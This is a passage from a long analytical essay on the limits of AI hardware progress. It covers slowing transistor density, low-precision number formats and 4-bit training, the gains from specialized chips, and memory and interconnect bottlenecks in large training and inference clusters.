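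Factory costs that the industry once absorbed easily have become a problem mainly because transistor density is growing so slowly. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion, makes 30,000 wafers a month and is depreciated over five years. Each of its 1.8 million wafers must then recover about $11,000, before materials, electricity and staff. When density doubled with each generation, the cost of a wafer could rise by half and transistors would still become 25% cheaper. With a density gain of 15%, any rise in wafer cost above 15% makes transistors more expensive.

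High fixed costs also favor a few large producers. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel have reached 2 nm-class production. GlobalFoundries, which once made AMD's chips, gave up on 7 nm in 2018.

The research needed to make chips denser has been getting more expensive for longer. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares the growth in chip density with the research effort behind it. It measures effort as an equivalent number of researchers, calculated by dividing semiconductor companies' total research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. Between 1971 and 2014, density grew steadily by about 35% a year, the rate of Moore's Law, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. Doubling density therefore took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

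Output per researcher fell by about 7% a year, so the effort needed to keep the same pace doubled every ten years. By the same arithmetic, with a constant number of researchers, the growth rate would have halved every decade.

The companies' research also produced new chip designs and lower power use, which density doesn't measure, so the study may overstate the decline. But it assumes that density was still growing at 35% a year in 2014, while TSMC's whole-chip figures since N5 imply about 8% a year. Unless research effort has shrunk, which is very unlikely, output per researcher has dropped sharply since the study's data end.

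### What could extend density

The industry is changing the transistor, the wiring and the printing machines at the same time. In the older fin design, the gate touches the silicon channel on three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds each of several thin, horizontal silicon sheets. This gives it better control over the current, so engineers can shorten the gate without much more leakage. They can also vary the width of the sheets to trade speed against power, whereas the fin design only lets them change the number of fins. TSMC adopted gate-all-around transistors with N2, so N2's 15% gain in density already includes their benefit.

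The wires that deliver power have traditionally shared the front of the chip with the wires that carry signals. Moving the power wires to the back frees space. *the pace of progress 4 years later* discusses this as a way to pack cells more tightly without printing finer features. Intel's 18A process, in production since 2025, already does it, and TSMC plans to follow with A16. The density gain happens only once and is limited, as TSMC's figure of 7 to 10% for A16 suggests. Manufacturers also have to thin the wafer until almost nothing is left behind the transistors, which makes it harder for heat to spread.

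Stacking transistors could increase density by more. Nearly every logic circuit pairs two types of transistor that sit side by side, and building one on top of the other could almost halve the area they take up. Density would less than double, because the wires above them would not shrink as much. Imec, a Belgian research center whose roadmap the industry follows closely, predicted in 2022 that stacked transistors would arrive around 2032.

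The remaining option is to print smaller features. The smallest feature a machine can print is proportional to the wavelength of its light divided by its numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect. Extreme ultraviolet machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and the newest raise the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. Features can then be 40% smaller, which in principle allows 2.8 times the density. Each new machine costs close to $400 million, about twice as much as its predecessor, and exposes only half the area at a time. A die as large as an H100 would not fit in one exposure, which gives designers another reason to use several smaller dies. Intel plans to use these machines for its 14A process, while TSMC has said it can make A14 without them.

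Roadmaps have been a poor guide to dates. The forecast that implied a billion transistors per square millimeter by 2028 would require an eightfold increase over the B200 in four years, and nothing TSMC has announced comes close. According to *the pace of progress 4 years later*, several items on that roadmap have slipped significantly. Its editors partly attribute the delays to advanced packaging, which lets companies build larger systems without finer wires. This is a reasonable explanation for why manufacturers are in less of a hurry, although packaging doesn't make the transistors themselves denser.

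News coverage can also make a laboratory prototype look like a product. In June 2026 IBM presented a design called nanostack, labeled as below 1 nm, which Killian (2026) covered under the headline *IBM Just Shattered Moore's Law With Sub-1 Nanometer Chips*. According to a Live Science headline, it fits 100 billion transistors in a space the size of a fingernail. IBM's 2 nm test chip, announced in May 2021, had 50 billion in a similar space. Doubling in five years is well behind Moore's Law, even though a laboratory doesn't have to make chips at a profit.

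TSMC began volume production of its own 2 nm process four and a half years after IBM announced the earlier prototype, and AMD's server chips arrived a year after that. With a similar delay, nanostack's density would reach products in the early 2030s, about when imec expects stacked transistors.

Materials that could replace silicon are further away. Some can form a working channel only a few atoms thick, which would let transistors keep shrinking after silicon starts to leak too much. *Chips in the Flatland* (2026) reviews the three processors that researchers have built this way. The first, in 2017, had 115 transistors, and the latest have about as many as the Intel 4004 of 1971, which had 2,300. Their clocks run about 100 times slower than those of comparable silicon chips.

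## How much chip design and lower precision can still add

AI chips have improved far faster than the transistors in them. Dally (2023) showed in *Hardware for Deep Learning* that Nvidia's best chip for running neural networks became about a thousand times as fast in ten years, and attributed only a factor of 2.5 to manufacturing. Most of the rest came from changes that designers can't repeat indefinitely, which is why Dettmers calls them one-off features. How much more these changes can add depends on how close each is to its limit.

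### The thousandfold gain

Nvidia's K20X of 2012 performed 3.94 trillion operations per second, and the H100 performs up to 4,000 trillion. Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, splits the increase into four factors:

| Source | Factor | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller numbers | 16× | 8 bits instead of 32 |
| Matrix instructions | 12.5× | One instruction does many operations |
| Manufacturing | 2.5× | From 28 nm to 5 nm |
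| Sparsity | 2× | The chip skips some multiplications by zero |

These factors multiply to 1,000, a doubling every year. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's own account of the talk, Merritt adds that each new processor now needs fresh inventions, whereas engineers used to rely on transistors getting smaller and faster.

Two of the factors changed the work being counted. An operation on 8-bit numbers is easier than one on 32-bit numbers, and the chip's rating includes multiplications that it skips. Without these two factors, the gain is 12.5 × 2.5, or about 31-fold in ten years. Transistor counts doubling every two years would give about the same gain, which is also close to the 30-fold gain Prather found for GPUs doing high-precision arithmetic.

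The split also understates manufacturing's contribution. Dally's chart puts the M40 of 2015 at 6.84 trillion operations per second, so the H100 was 585 times as fast. A factor of ten came from having ten times as many transistors. Better design and a faster clock provided the rest by making each transistor do about 58 times as much.

Matrix instructions helped because they spread the energy a chip spends fetching and decoding an instruction and its inputs over many operations. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction on a GPU. A single 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5 picojoules, so less than 5% of the energy goes into arithmetic. An instruction that multiplies whole blocks of 8-bit numbers takes 160 picojoules, so the same overhead is only 16% of the total, and removing all of it would save no more than that.

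An ordinary processor uses about 250 picojoules to execute a 16-bit addition instruction, though the addition itself needs only 0.032 picojoules. *Arch2030* (2016) estimated that specialized hardware could be up to 10,000 times as energy-efficient per operation as software on a general-purpose chip. AI accelerators have already achieved most of that gain.

Nvidia says each B200 GPU in its newer GB200 system performs up to 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity, five times the H100's best rate. Halving the number of bits accounts for a factor of 2, adding a second die for another 2, and everything else for the remaining 1.25. The GB300 version, released in 2025, runs 4-bit arithmetic six times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, compared with four times on the GB200. Nvidia made room for this partly by removing most of the chip's capacity for 64-bit arithmetic and for 8-bit integer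 arithmetic.

Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, stays at 4-bit precision. Nvidia advertises 35,000 trillion operations per second for training, which is 2.3 times the GB300's rate without sparsity, and the chip has 1.6 times as many transistors. Designers can therefore still find gains without lowering precision, although some of this gain probably came from devoting more of the chip to 4-bit arithmetic.

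### What fewer bits save

A circuit multiplies two n-bit whole numbers by multiplying every bit of one by every bit of the other and adding the results. That takes n × n small products, so going from 32 bits to 8 cuts them from 1,024 to 64. In Dally's figures for a 45 nm process, the energy of a multiplication falls from 3.1 picojoules to 0.2, and the circuit's area falls from 3,495 square micrometers to 282. Both savings are close to the 16-fold drop in small products. Addition saves less because an adder shrinks only in proportion to the number of bits.

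A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size, and a fraction that sets its exact value. When a chip multiplies two of these numbers, it only has to multiply their fractions. This takes 64 small products in the 16-bit format most common in AI, 16 in the usual 8-bit format and 4 in the 4-bit format, so halving the bits makes the multiplier about four times simpler.

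Whole chips gain less from lower precision than their multipliers do, because the work of moving numbers shrinks only in proportion to the number of bits, and because chips add up the results at higher precision. On the GB200, each halving of the number of bits doubles the speed.

Number formats have few bits left to remove. The 4-bit format can represent only zero and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Halving the bits twice more would leave 1 bit, enough only for a sign. If each halving doubled the speed, the remaining gain from lower precision would be fourfold.

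Such coarse numbers work only because groups of them share a scale. NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, gives every 16 numbers an 8-bit scale. If the largest number in a group is 30, the scale is 5, and each positive number in the group is rounded to 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10, 15, 20 or 30, so a 1 becomes 0. The rival format MXFP4 uses groups of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales. With a scale of 8, the available values are 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24, 32 and 48, so the 30 becomes 32 and the 48 goes unused. NVFP4's scales add half a bit per number. With 2-bit numbers, the same scales would take up a fifth of the total storage.

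Dally suggests making better use of the same four bits by spacing the values evenly on a logarithmic scale instead. The worst rounding error would be 9%, compared with 33% for 4-bit whole numbers and 13% for a similar floating-point format. Multiplying two values would only require adding their logarithms, though adding the values themselves would become harder.

### Training with 4-bit numbers

Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, mostly with 4-bit arithmetic. For most of the run, its loss was less than 1% higher than that of a model trained at 8 bits, and the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% at the end. Test scores were nearly the same, with the 4-bit model scoring 62.58% on MMLU-Pro and the 8-bit model 62.62%. Only coding was clearly worse, at 56.7% compared with 59.5%, and Nvidia suspects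 that this difference was noise in the tests.

The method depends on several precautions. Training adjusts each weight (a number the model learns) using a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change. Rounding gradients to the nearest value can push many of them the same way, so the errors build up. Nvidia instead rounded them at random, so that 2.2 becomes 2 four times out of five and 3 otherwise, which is right on average. It also mixed neighboring numbers together so that one huge value would not cause the rest of its group to round to zero. Finally, it kept 16% of the main layers at 16 bits, because training broke down when all of them used 4 bits.

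Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best parts of several 4-bit training methods and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. The final loss was just under 1.2% higher than with 16-bit training for an 8-billion-parameter model, and about 0.8% higher for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller, respectively, than with Nvidia's earlier method. But training of the 8-billion-parameter model still broke down after 300 billion tokens if every layer used 4 bits. Weaker methods often looked better early in training, so short trials are a poor guide to which method works best.

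*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes what its makers believe is the largest 4-bit training run so far and reports an average gap below 0.4%. At three points in the run, the team switched a copy of the model to 16-bit arithmetic and trained it on 74 billion more tokens. This test was less demanding because the copies inherited trillions of tokens of 4-bit training. It doesn't measure how good a model trained at 16 bits from the start would have been.

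Closing even a small gap in loss takes substantially more computing, because loss falls slowly as computing grows. With an exponent of 0.05, lowering the loss by 1% takes about 22% more computing. Nvidia's comparison of the two 4-bit formats implies an even larger increase, since MXFP4 ended about one percentage point behind NVFP4 and needed 36% more data to catch up.

The speedup is also smaller than the chip's peak rate suggests, because some of the work stays at 16 bits (Amdahl's law). If that share is 15% and the rest runs four times as fast, training as a whole runs 1 ÷ (0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 4), or 2.8 times as fast as at 16 bits. Training entirely at 8 bits would be twice as fast as at 16 bits, so 4-bit arithmetic adds a factor of only 1.4. Making up for a loss gap of 0.8% reduces that factor to about 1.2.

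On a GB300 the same calculation gives a factor of about 1.5, and keeping the sensitive layers at 8 bits instead of 16 would raise it to about 2. These estimates are generous because they ignore other work that stays at higher precision, such as parts of attention. The doubling Fu hoped for from 4-bit training is therefore near the top of the plausible range.

Running a finished model at 4 bits loses less accuracy. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares 16-bit and 4-bit versions of the same model. Both score 52.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. The 4-bit version does worse on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line (22.1% against 24.4%), and better on GDPval, a test of professional tasks (19.1% against 17.2%).

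Models released as 4-bit usually also contain many numbers stored at higher precision. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) finds that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking store their experts at 4 bits but keep attention and several other parts at higher precision. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that DeepSeek adapted its model to 4-bit weights only after the main training, and still used 8-bit versions of the expert weights for calculations during the adaptation. This approach mainly saves memory when the model runs and does not make the main training cheaper.

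### How many bits are best

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at various precisions to find the most economical one. In their formula, rounding has the same effect as removing parameters. A model with N parameters trained at P bits learns like a model with

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

where γ is a constant fitted to the experiments. The cube is there because training rounds three sets of numbers: the weights, the values that pass between layers, and the values that attention stores. Cost is proportional to P, so using fewer bits frees computing for a larger model or more data. Below some point, though, each bit removed costs more effective parameters than it pays for. The best precision came out at 7 to 8 bits for any budget. Below 4 bits, a model would have to be more than four times as large to compensate.

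Better training methods have since lowered the estimate of the best precision. *QuEST* (2025) reports stable training even at 1 bit, but found the best trade-off at 4 bits, slightly ahead of 3 and consistently ahead of higher precisions. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) puts the optimum between 4 and 8 bits over a wide range of computing budgets, with more bits being better at larger budgets.

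*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) also finds that larger runs need more bits, because some of the rounding error never goes away. In one example, a weight should be 0.25, but the model can use only whole numbers. Training keeps a precise copy of the weight and adjusts it after each step. While the rounded weight is 0, the adjustments push the copy up until it rounds to 1, and the next adjustment pushes the copy back down. The rounded weight repeats 1, 0, 0, 0 forever, and its average loss is three times what it would be if it stayed at 0.

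As the compute budget grows, other errors shrink but the error from low precision remains, so extra bits become worth the extra computing time. Kim and colleagues consider a chip that runs 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as 16-bit, and 8-bit arithmetic 1.8 times as fast. By their formula, using 8 bits for all of training is best above about 5 × 10^22 operations. A run on 10,000 chips for 100 days uses about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, so on this estimate every leading model should train at 8 bits.

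That conclusion is extrapolated from much smaller experiments. The largest model in them had 910 million parameters and was trained on at most 35.8 billion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10^20 operations, or 1/250 of the threshold. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) also shows that, in a simplified mathematical model of training, low precision does not necessarily put a lower limit on the error.

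In Nvidia's largest run, Nemotron 3 Ultra, the loss gap was about the same after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, so it was not growing quickly. But a permanent error would also produce a constant gap, and making up that gap takes more compute as loss becomes harder to reduce. Whether large runs should use 4 bits or 8 is still disputed, but even *QuEST*, the paper most favorable to low precision, offers no economic reason to go below 4.

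### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The accelerator wall*, argued that specialized chips depend on better transistors much more than their designers' successes suggest. To separate the two, they defined

specialization return = total gain ÷ gain from better transistors

They estimated the transistors' contribution using datasheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs, which let them predict a chip's performance from its manufacturing process, area, clock speed and power. If a new chip is ten times as fast as an older one and its transistors account for a factor of eight, design accounts for the remaining factor of 1.25.

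Bitcoin mining is the study's clearest case. Miners earn bitcoins by running a fixed formula, SHA-256, on huge numbers of guesses until one gives a suitable result. The best specialized chips did this about 600,000 times as fast per unit of area as the ordinary processor in the study, but most of the design gain came with the switch to specialized chips. Speed per area rose 510-fold between the first specialized chips, made at 130 nm, and the 16 nm chips of 2016. Better transistors account for a factor of 307 and better design for a factor of 1.7, with no design gain in the last two years of that period.

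Video-decoding chips became 64 times as fast, but the fastest made worse use of their transistors than the oldest. GPUs drew game graphics up to 16 times as fast, but their specialization return was only 1.0 to 1.6. Design helped more with neural networks, improving results on FPGAs (chips whose circuits users can rewire) by up to six times in a few years. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected these gains to level off as the field matured.

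They then projected how much more each kind of chip could improve at 5 nm, which they assumed would be the last process node. The low figures come from a curve in which gains grow with the logarithm of transistor capability, and the high figures from one in which gains grow in proportion to it.

| Use | Earlier gain in speed | Further gain in speed | Further gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
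| Video decoding | 64× | 3–130× | 1.2–14× |
| Game graphics (GPU) | 16× | 1.4–2.5× | 1.4–1.7× |
| Neural networks (FPGA) | 22.5× | 2.1–3.4× | 2.7–3.5× |
| Bitcoin mining | 600× | 2–20× | 1.4–5× |

The forecast for mining was too low. It ranged from 24 billion guesses per joule, based on the curve that generally fit energy efficiency better, to about 82 billion. Bitmain lists its 2024 S21 XP Hydro miner at 83 billion and the S23 Hydro, announced in 2025, at about 105 billion. The forecast may have been too low partly because 5 nm was not the last node. The broader claim, that miners improve mainly when transistors do, could still be correct.

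AI chips avoided the pattern because designers could change the computation itself, since a neural network still works when its numbers are stored in fewer bits or some of its weights are removed. A cryptocurrency-mining chip has to compute SHA-256 exactly. The blog Computer Architecture Today calls such fields confined because there are few ways to build the same formula in hardware.

By Dally's figures, the gain per transistor from the M40 to the H100 was about 58-fold, but lower-precision numbers and sparsity account for a factor of 32. The remaining factor of 1.8, part of which came from a faster clock, is close to the 1.7 for Bitcoin miners. If AI developers could no longer simplify the arithmetic, their chips would probably improve little faster than their transistors. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, which Dally co-wrote, attributes most of the speedup of specialized chips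 to parallelism, and adding parallel units takes more transistors.

### Skipping work and building for one model

Sparsity could in principle still speed up chips, since a network with 90% zeros could skip nine-tenths of its multiplications. But chips have trouble exploiting zeros in random places. Nvidia's circuits require two of every four neighboring weights to be zero, which limits the gain to a factor of 2. For 4-bit arithmetic on the GB300, Nvidia advertises a gain of only a third.

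*VR-SparseQuant* (2026) combines this pattern with 4-bit numbers on Rubin chips. It outperformed ordinary 4-bit rounding of the values passing between layers on three of four tests when applied to the experts of a DeepSeek model. Mixture-of-experts models skip far more work by leaving whole blocks of the network idle. This saving comes from the model's design and needs no special circuits, so developers can get it on any chip.

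Designers can also build a chip for one kind of model. Google's first TPU was 80 times as energy-efficient as ordinary processors at running neural networks, but a new design now has to beat GPUs that already specialize in the same arithmetic. Dally describes a small test chip for transformers that performs 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt, about ten times his figure for the H100 at 8 bits. It reaches this efficiency at a very low voltage, where it runs much more slowly than at full voltage, so matching a GPU's speed that way would take far more silicon.

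The startup Taalas went further in February 2026 with a chip that has a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuits. The company says the chip generates about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, roughly ten times as fast as the best alternatives. The chip doesn't have to fetch weights from separate memory, but it can't run a different model, and Taalas acknowledges that using very low-precision numbers reduces quality.

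Such a chip is worthwhile only if enough customers use the same model for long enough that the savings in operation cover the cost of designing it. *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (2021) estimates that designing a dedicated chip for running neural networks takes about 65 engineer-years. Prices at the newest node have so far risen, although González expected transistors to become so cheap after the end of Moore's Law that even rarely used specialized circuits would be worthwhile.

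### AI systems that help design chips

Lower-precision number formats, matrix instructions and structured sparsity each raise performance once, and later chips merely keep the gain. Design tuning can keep adding gains because every new manufacturing process and AI model creates new choices to optimize. AI systems could make that work cheaper and more thorough.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, presented in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to code, tests each version automatically and builds on the best. It found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU, and Google's engineers adopted the change. Google reported that the design tools used later in the process independently found the same saving, so the chip gained little from AlphaEvolve's change.

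AlphaEvolve did more for software. It sped up an important kernel for training Google's Gemini models by 23%, but this shortened their training by only 1% because the kernel is a small part of the work. It also made one implementation of FlashAttention up to 32.5% faster.

Google reported in 2024 that AlphaChip, its system for arranging blocks on a chip, had shortened the wiring in parts of its latest TPU by 6.2% compared with human designs. Igor Markov, whose work on the limits of computing also covers wiring, has disputed the research behind AlphaChip and argued that conventional software performs just as well.

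These gains are a few percent each, and it would take hundreds of them to match Dally's thousandfold gain. The models behind AlphaEvolve are several generations old, so newer ones may find more, but the same limits apply to how far bits and overhead can be cut.

AI may help more by shortening the design process. Dally said in 2022 that about ten people used to spend most of a year laying out the standard building blocks for a new manufacturing process, and that an AI system did most of this work in a few days on a few GPUs. Designers usually settle a chip's main features years before customers can use it, and the leading models change in the meantime. If designers could finish in months, they could fit each generation of chips to current models and gain from the better fit each time.

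## How memory and networks limit large AI systems

A better chip design is useful only if data arrives fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, and in large AI systems it often doesn't. An accelerator keeps most of a model in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. When a model is too large for one accelerator, a network carries data between several. Memory and networks have both improved more slowly than arithmetic, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

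William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the memory wall in 1995. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeats their argument. Suppose a program finds 80% of its data in the cache and fetches the other 20% from main memory. If each fetch takes more than five clock cycles, memory limits the program's speed, and a faster processor just spends more of its time waiting for data.

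### When memory sets the speed

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory:

arithmetic intensity = operations ÷ bytes moved

The roofline model uses it to find the highest speed a chip can reach on a given program:

maximum speed = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes that memory delivers per second. A chip's maximum speed on a task rises with the task's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved from memory, until intensity equals the chip's peak speed divided by its bandwidth, and then stays flat. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one version of Nvidia's B300 has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second. Its 8-bit peak is twice that, and its memory delivers 8 trillion bytes (8 terabytes) per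 second, so faster arithmetic doesn't help 8-bit work below about 560 operations per byte.

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can generate text for one user. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. Each new token requires about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The B300 could do these 140 billion operations in 0.03 milliseconds, but it also has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory, which takes 8.75 milliseconds. The user therefore gets at most 114 tokens per second, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. *MLSYSIM* (2026) simulates a similar case with an 8-billion-parameter model. Raising memory bandwidth by 10% shortens the time per token by 8.8%, while raising peak FLOP/s by 10% has no effect.

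Serving many users together raises the arithmetic intensity, because the chip reads each weight once and uses it for everyone's next token. With about 280 users, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights. Each user would still get 114 tokens per second, and the chip would produce about 32,000 tokens per second in total.

In practice the chip runs out of memory first. Each conversation needs its own key-value cache, which stores results from earlier tokens that the model rereads for each new token. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, the cache for a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes about 1.3 gigabytes at 8 bits per value. The B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so after storing the weights it has room for 166 such conversations.

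| Users | Data read per token | Time to read it | Time for the arithmetic | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 GB | 8.9 ms | 0.03 ms | 112 | 112 |
| 32 | 112 GB | 14 ms | 1.0 ms | 71 | 2,290 |
| 166 | 288 GB | 36 ms | 5.2 ms | 28 | 4,620 |

Even with its memory full, the chip uses only about 15% of its peak arithmetic speed. This helps explain why Fu finds that utilization below 10% is common when companies run finished models. Shorter conversations or smaller caches would raise utilization.

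Reading a prompt is much more efficient than generating text, since the model can process all the prompt's tokens at once. *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that generating text with the Qwen3 model moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as processing the prompt. Ma and Patterson (2026) note in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that companies often run the two phases on separate servers.

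Mixture-of-experts models make it harder to share weights across users. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in a layer and sends each token to eight of them. If 256 users each generate a token, each expert handles only eight tokens on average, so the chip does much less work each time it reads that expert's weights.

### How far arithmetic has pulled ahead

Gholami and colleagues compared server hardware over 20 years:

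| | Growth every two years | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed | 3.0× | 60,000× |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6× | 100× |
| Bandwidth between chips | 1.4× | 30× |

Lower precision accounts for part of the 60,000-fold gain. It also reduces the amount of data to move, so the gap in useful work is somewhat smaller. Nvidia's data-center GPUs can be compared at a fixed 16-bit precision. Fernandez and colleagues list the specifications of the first three GPUs, and adding the B300 brings the comparison up to date.

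| GPU | Year | Peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte at the corner | Link to nearby GPUs (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 0.9 | 139 | 300 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 2.0 | 156 | 600 |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 3.35 | 296 | 900 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 281 | 1,800 |

From the V100 to the B300, arithmetic throughput grew 18-fold, memory bandwidth about ninefold, and the bandwidth of links between GPUs sixfold. Most of the gap between arithmetic and memory opened with the H100. Since then, memory bandwidth has kept pace with 16-bit arithmetic.

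Memory bandwidth has not quite kept up with computing speed at the lowest precision each chip supports. The H100 can perform about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one 8-bit number, and a full-speed B300 can perform about 940 in the time it takes to read one 4-bit number. Rubin, the 2026 generation, would lower the ratio to about 800 at the memory bandwidth Nvidia first advertised, 22 terabytes per second. Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since cut Rubin's bandwidth by 13% so that more of its suppliers' memory would qualify. If the cut applies to the advertised figure, the ratio would be back above 900.

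Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, expect the gap to keep growing. Nvidia has kept it roughly steady in its recent chips, but only by buying more memory for each one. An H100 has five stacks of HBM, while Blackwell and Rubin GPUs have eight, and each stack is faster.

### Distance and the cost of moving data

Dettmers gives a physical reason for the memory wall. The resources needed for local computation hardly change, while the amount needed to move data "scales quadratically with distance". Delay in a plain wire does scale this way, because resistance and capacitance both grow with the wire's length and the delay is proportional to their product. If a signal takes one unit of time to cross a millimeter, it takes 100 units to cross ten millimeters.

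Designers avoid this by placing repeaters, which are small amplifiers, along the wire, so that delay grows in proportion to distance. Suppose each millimeter of wire takes one unit of time and has a repeater that adds another. Ten millimeters then take 20 units and twenty take 40, compared with 400 for a plain 20-millimeter wire.

The energy needed to send a bit also grows in proportion to distance. The signal has to charge the wire, and the energy this takes depends on the wire's capacitance, which doubles when the length doubles. Repeaters use some energy too, but their number is also proportional to length.

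Dettmers's example of large caches being slower than small ones doesn't show quadratic growth either. A cache with four times the capacity has about four times the area but is only twice as wide. With repeaters, a signal takes about twice as long to cross it, so delay grows with the square root of capacity.

A weaker version of the argument holds up. As Dettmers says, computation becomes more efficient with each generation, but data movement doesn't. When manufacturers shrink a wire's width and height to 0.7 of their former size, its cross-section halves and its resistance per millimeter doubles. With optimally spaced repeaters, a signal still takes about 20% longer to cross the same distance, even if transistors become 1.4 times as fast. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that reading from off-chip DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, takes roughly 100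 times as much energy as reading from memory on the chip.

Dettmers also says that designers could "easily" put 10 exaflops (10^19 operations per second) on one chip but could not supply it with data. Such a chip would reach a power limit first, because it would draw over 100 kilowatts even at the efficiency of Dally's low-voltage test chip.

### Splitting a model across chips

Training also has the overhead of moving data between chips. Developers combine several ways of dividing the work, each requiring a different kind of communication.

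In data parallelism, GPUs with identical copies of the model work on different text and add up their gradients after each step. Each GPU receives about two numbers per parameter, or 280 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. At 50 gigabytes per second, the speed of an H100's connection to other servers, this takes 5.6 seconds. GPUs therefore send gradients while they are still calculating. A model this large also doesn't fit in one H100, so developers often use sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores part of the model and fetches the rest layer by layer.

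Tensor parallelism splits each matrix between GPUs, which must then combine their partial results in every layer. Because the GPUs exchange data so often, developers usually keep them within one server, where the links carry about nine times as much data per GPU as the network outside.

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a different set of layers, and data passes from one to the next as on an assembly line. It needs little communication, but the later GPUs start with nothing to do and the earlier ones finish first. With P stages and a batch of text cut into m pieces, the idle share is

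idle share = (P − 1) ÷ (P − 1 + m)

With eight pipeline stages and a batch split into eight pieces, GPUs are idle 47% of the time. Splitting the batch into 64 pieces lowers this to 10%, but smaller pieces have lower arithmetic intensity. Newer schedules can remove nearly all the idle time by moving some gradient calculations into the gaps.

### What training clusters lose

Fernandez and colleagues measured a 37% drop in output per chip on a cluster that used only sharded data parallelism. The GPUs collected each layer by passing pieces of the model around a ring, so each added GPU made this take longer, while the amount of calculation per GPU stayed the same. With up to about 128 GPUs, the communication could finish during the calculation, but with more, the GPUs had to wait for it.

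Much of this loss was avoidable. At 2,048 GPUs, adding tensor parallelism raised output by 53% and power by only 30 watts per chip. If this gain applies to the same run, output per chip would recover to about 96% of its level at 128 GPUs. The exponent of 0.83 therefore describes one way of dividing the work, not clusters in general.

When the total work per step was fixed, utilization fell below 15% at 256 GPUs, even with the best combination of methods. At 512 to 2,048 GPUs, utilization fell by more than 30%. Adding chips to finish the same work sooner leaves each chip with too little to calculate between messages, a limit that resembles Amdahl's law.

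Faster chips also spent a larger share of their time waiting. The same training job ran at 60% utilization on A100s and 41% on H100s, using the best methods for each. The H100's peak speed is 3.2 times the A100's, but it trained the model only about 2.2 times as fast because its memory and links had improved far less.

More recent training runs show that scaling also depends heavily on the model and on tuning. Engineers tuned Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, for the Swiss supercomputer Alps, and *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes tests on 32 to 4,096 GPUs. With the total work fixed, efficiency on 4,096 GPUs was around 80%. If the smallest cluster is the baseline, 128 times the chips gave about 102 times the output, an exponent of 0.95. The engineers reached this efficiency by changing how they divided the model and by combining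 many small messages, each of which had its own delay.

| Model | Chips | Utilization at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | H100 | 38–43% |
| Apertus 70B | Hopper generation, 4,096 GPUs | about 31% |
| Beam | B300 | 21% |

The Llama figure comes from *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), and the Apertus figure follows from its speed of 723 tokens per second per GPU. Beam's 21% is for steady running, and slow periods after restarts lowered its average to 18%. A B300 at 21% does about 470 trillion useful operations per second, only about 1.2 times as many as an H100 at 40%, although its peak is 2.3 times as high. This shows that low utilization persists on newer hardware, but it isn't a fair test of the chips, because Beam uses only some of its parameters for each token and so does less arithmetic for the data it moves.

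In the largest clusters, delay grows with distance because messages travel through longer cables and more switches. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) reports that messages between racks take seven times as long to arrive as messages within a rack. Messages between zones of a data center take 15 times as long as those within a rack, and messages between buildings take 30 times as long.

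### How large a training run can get

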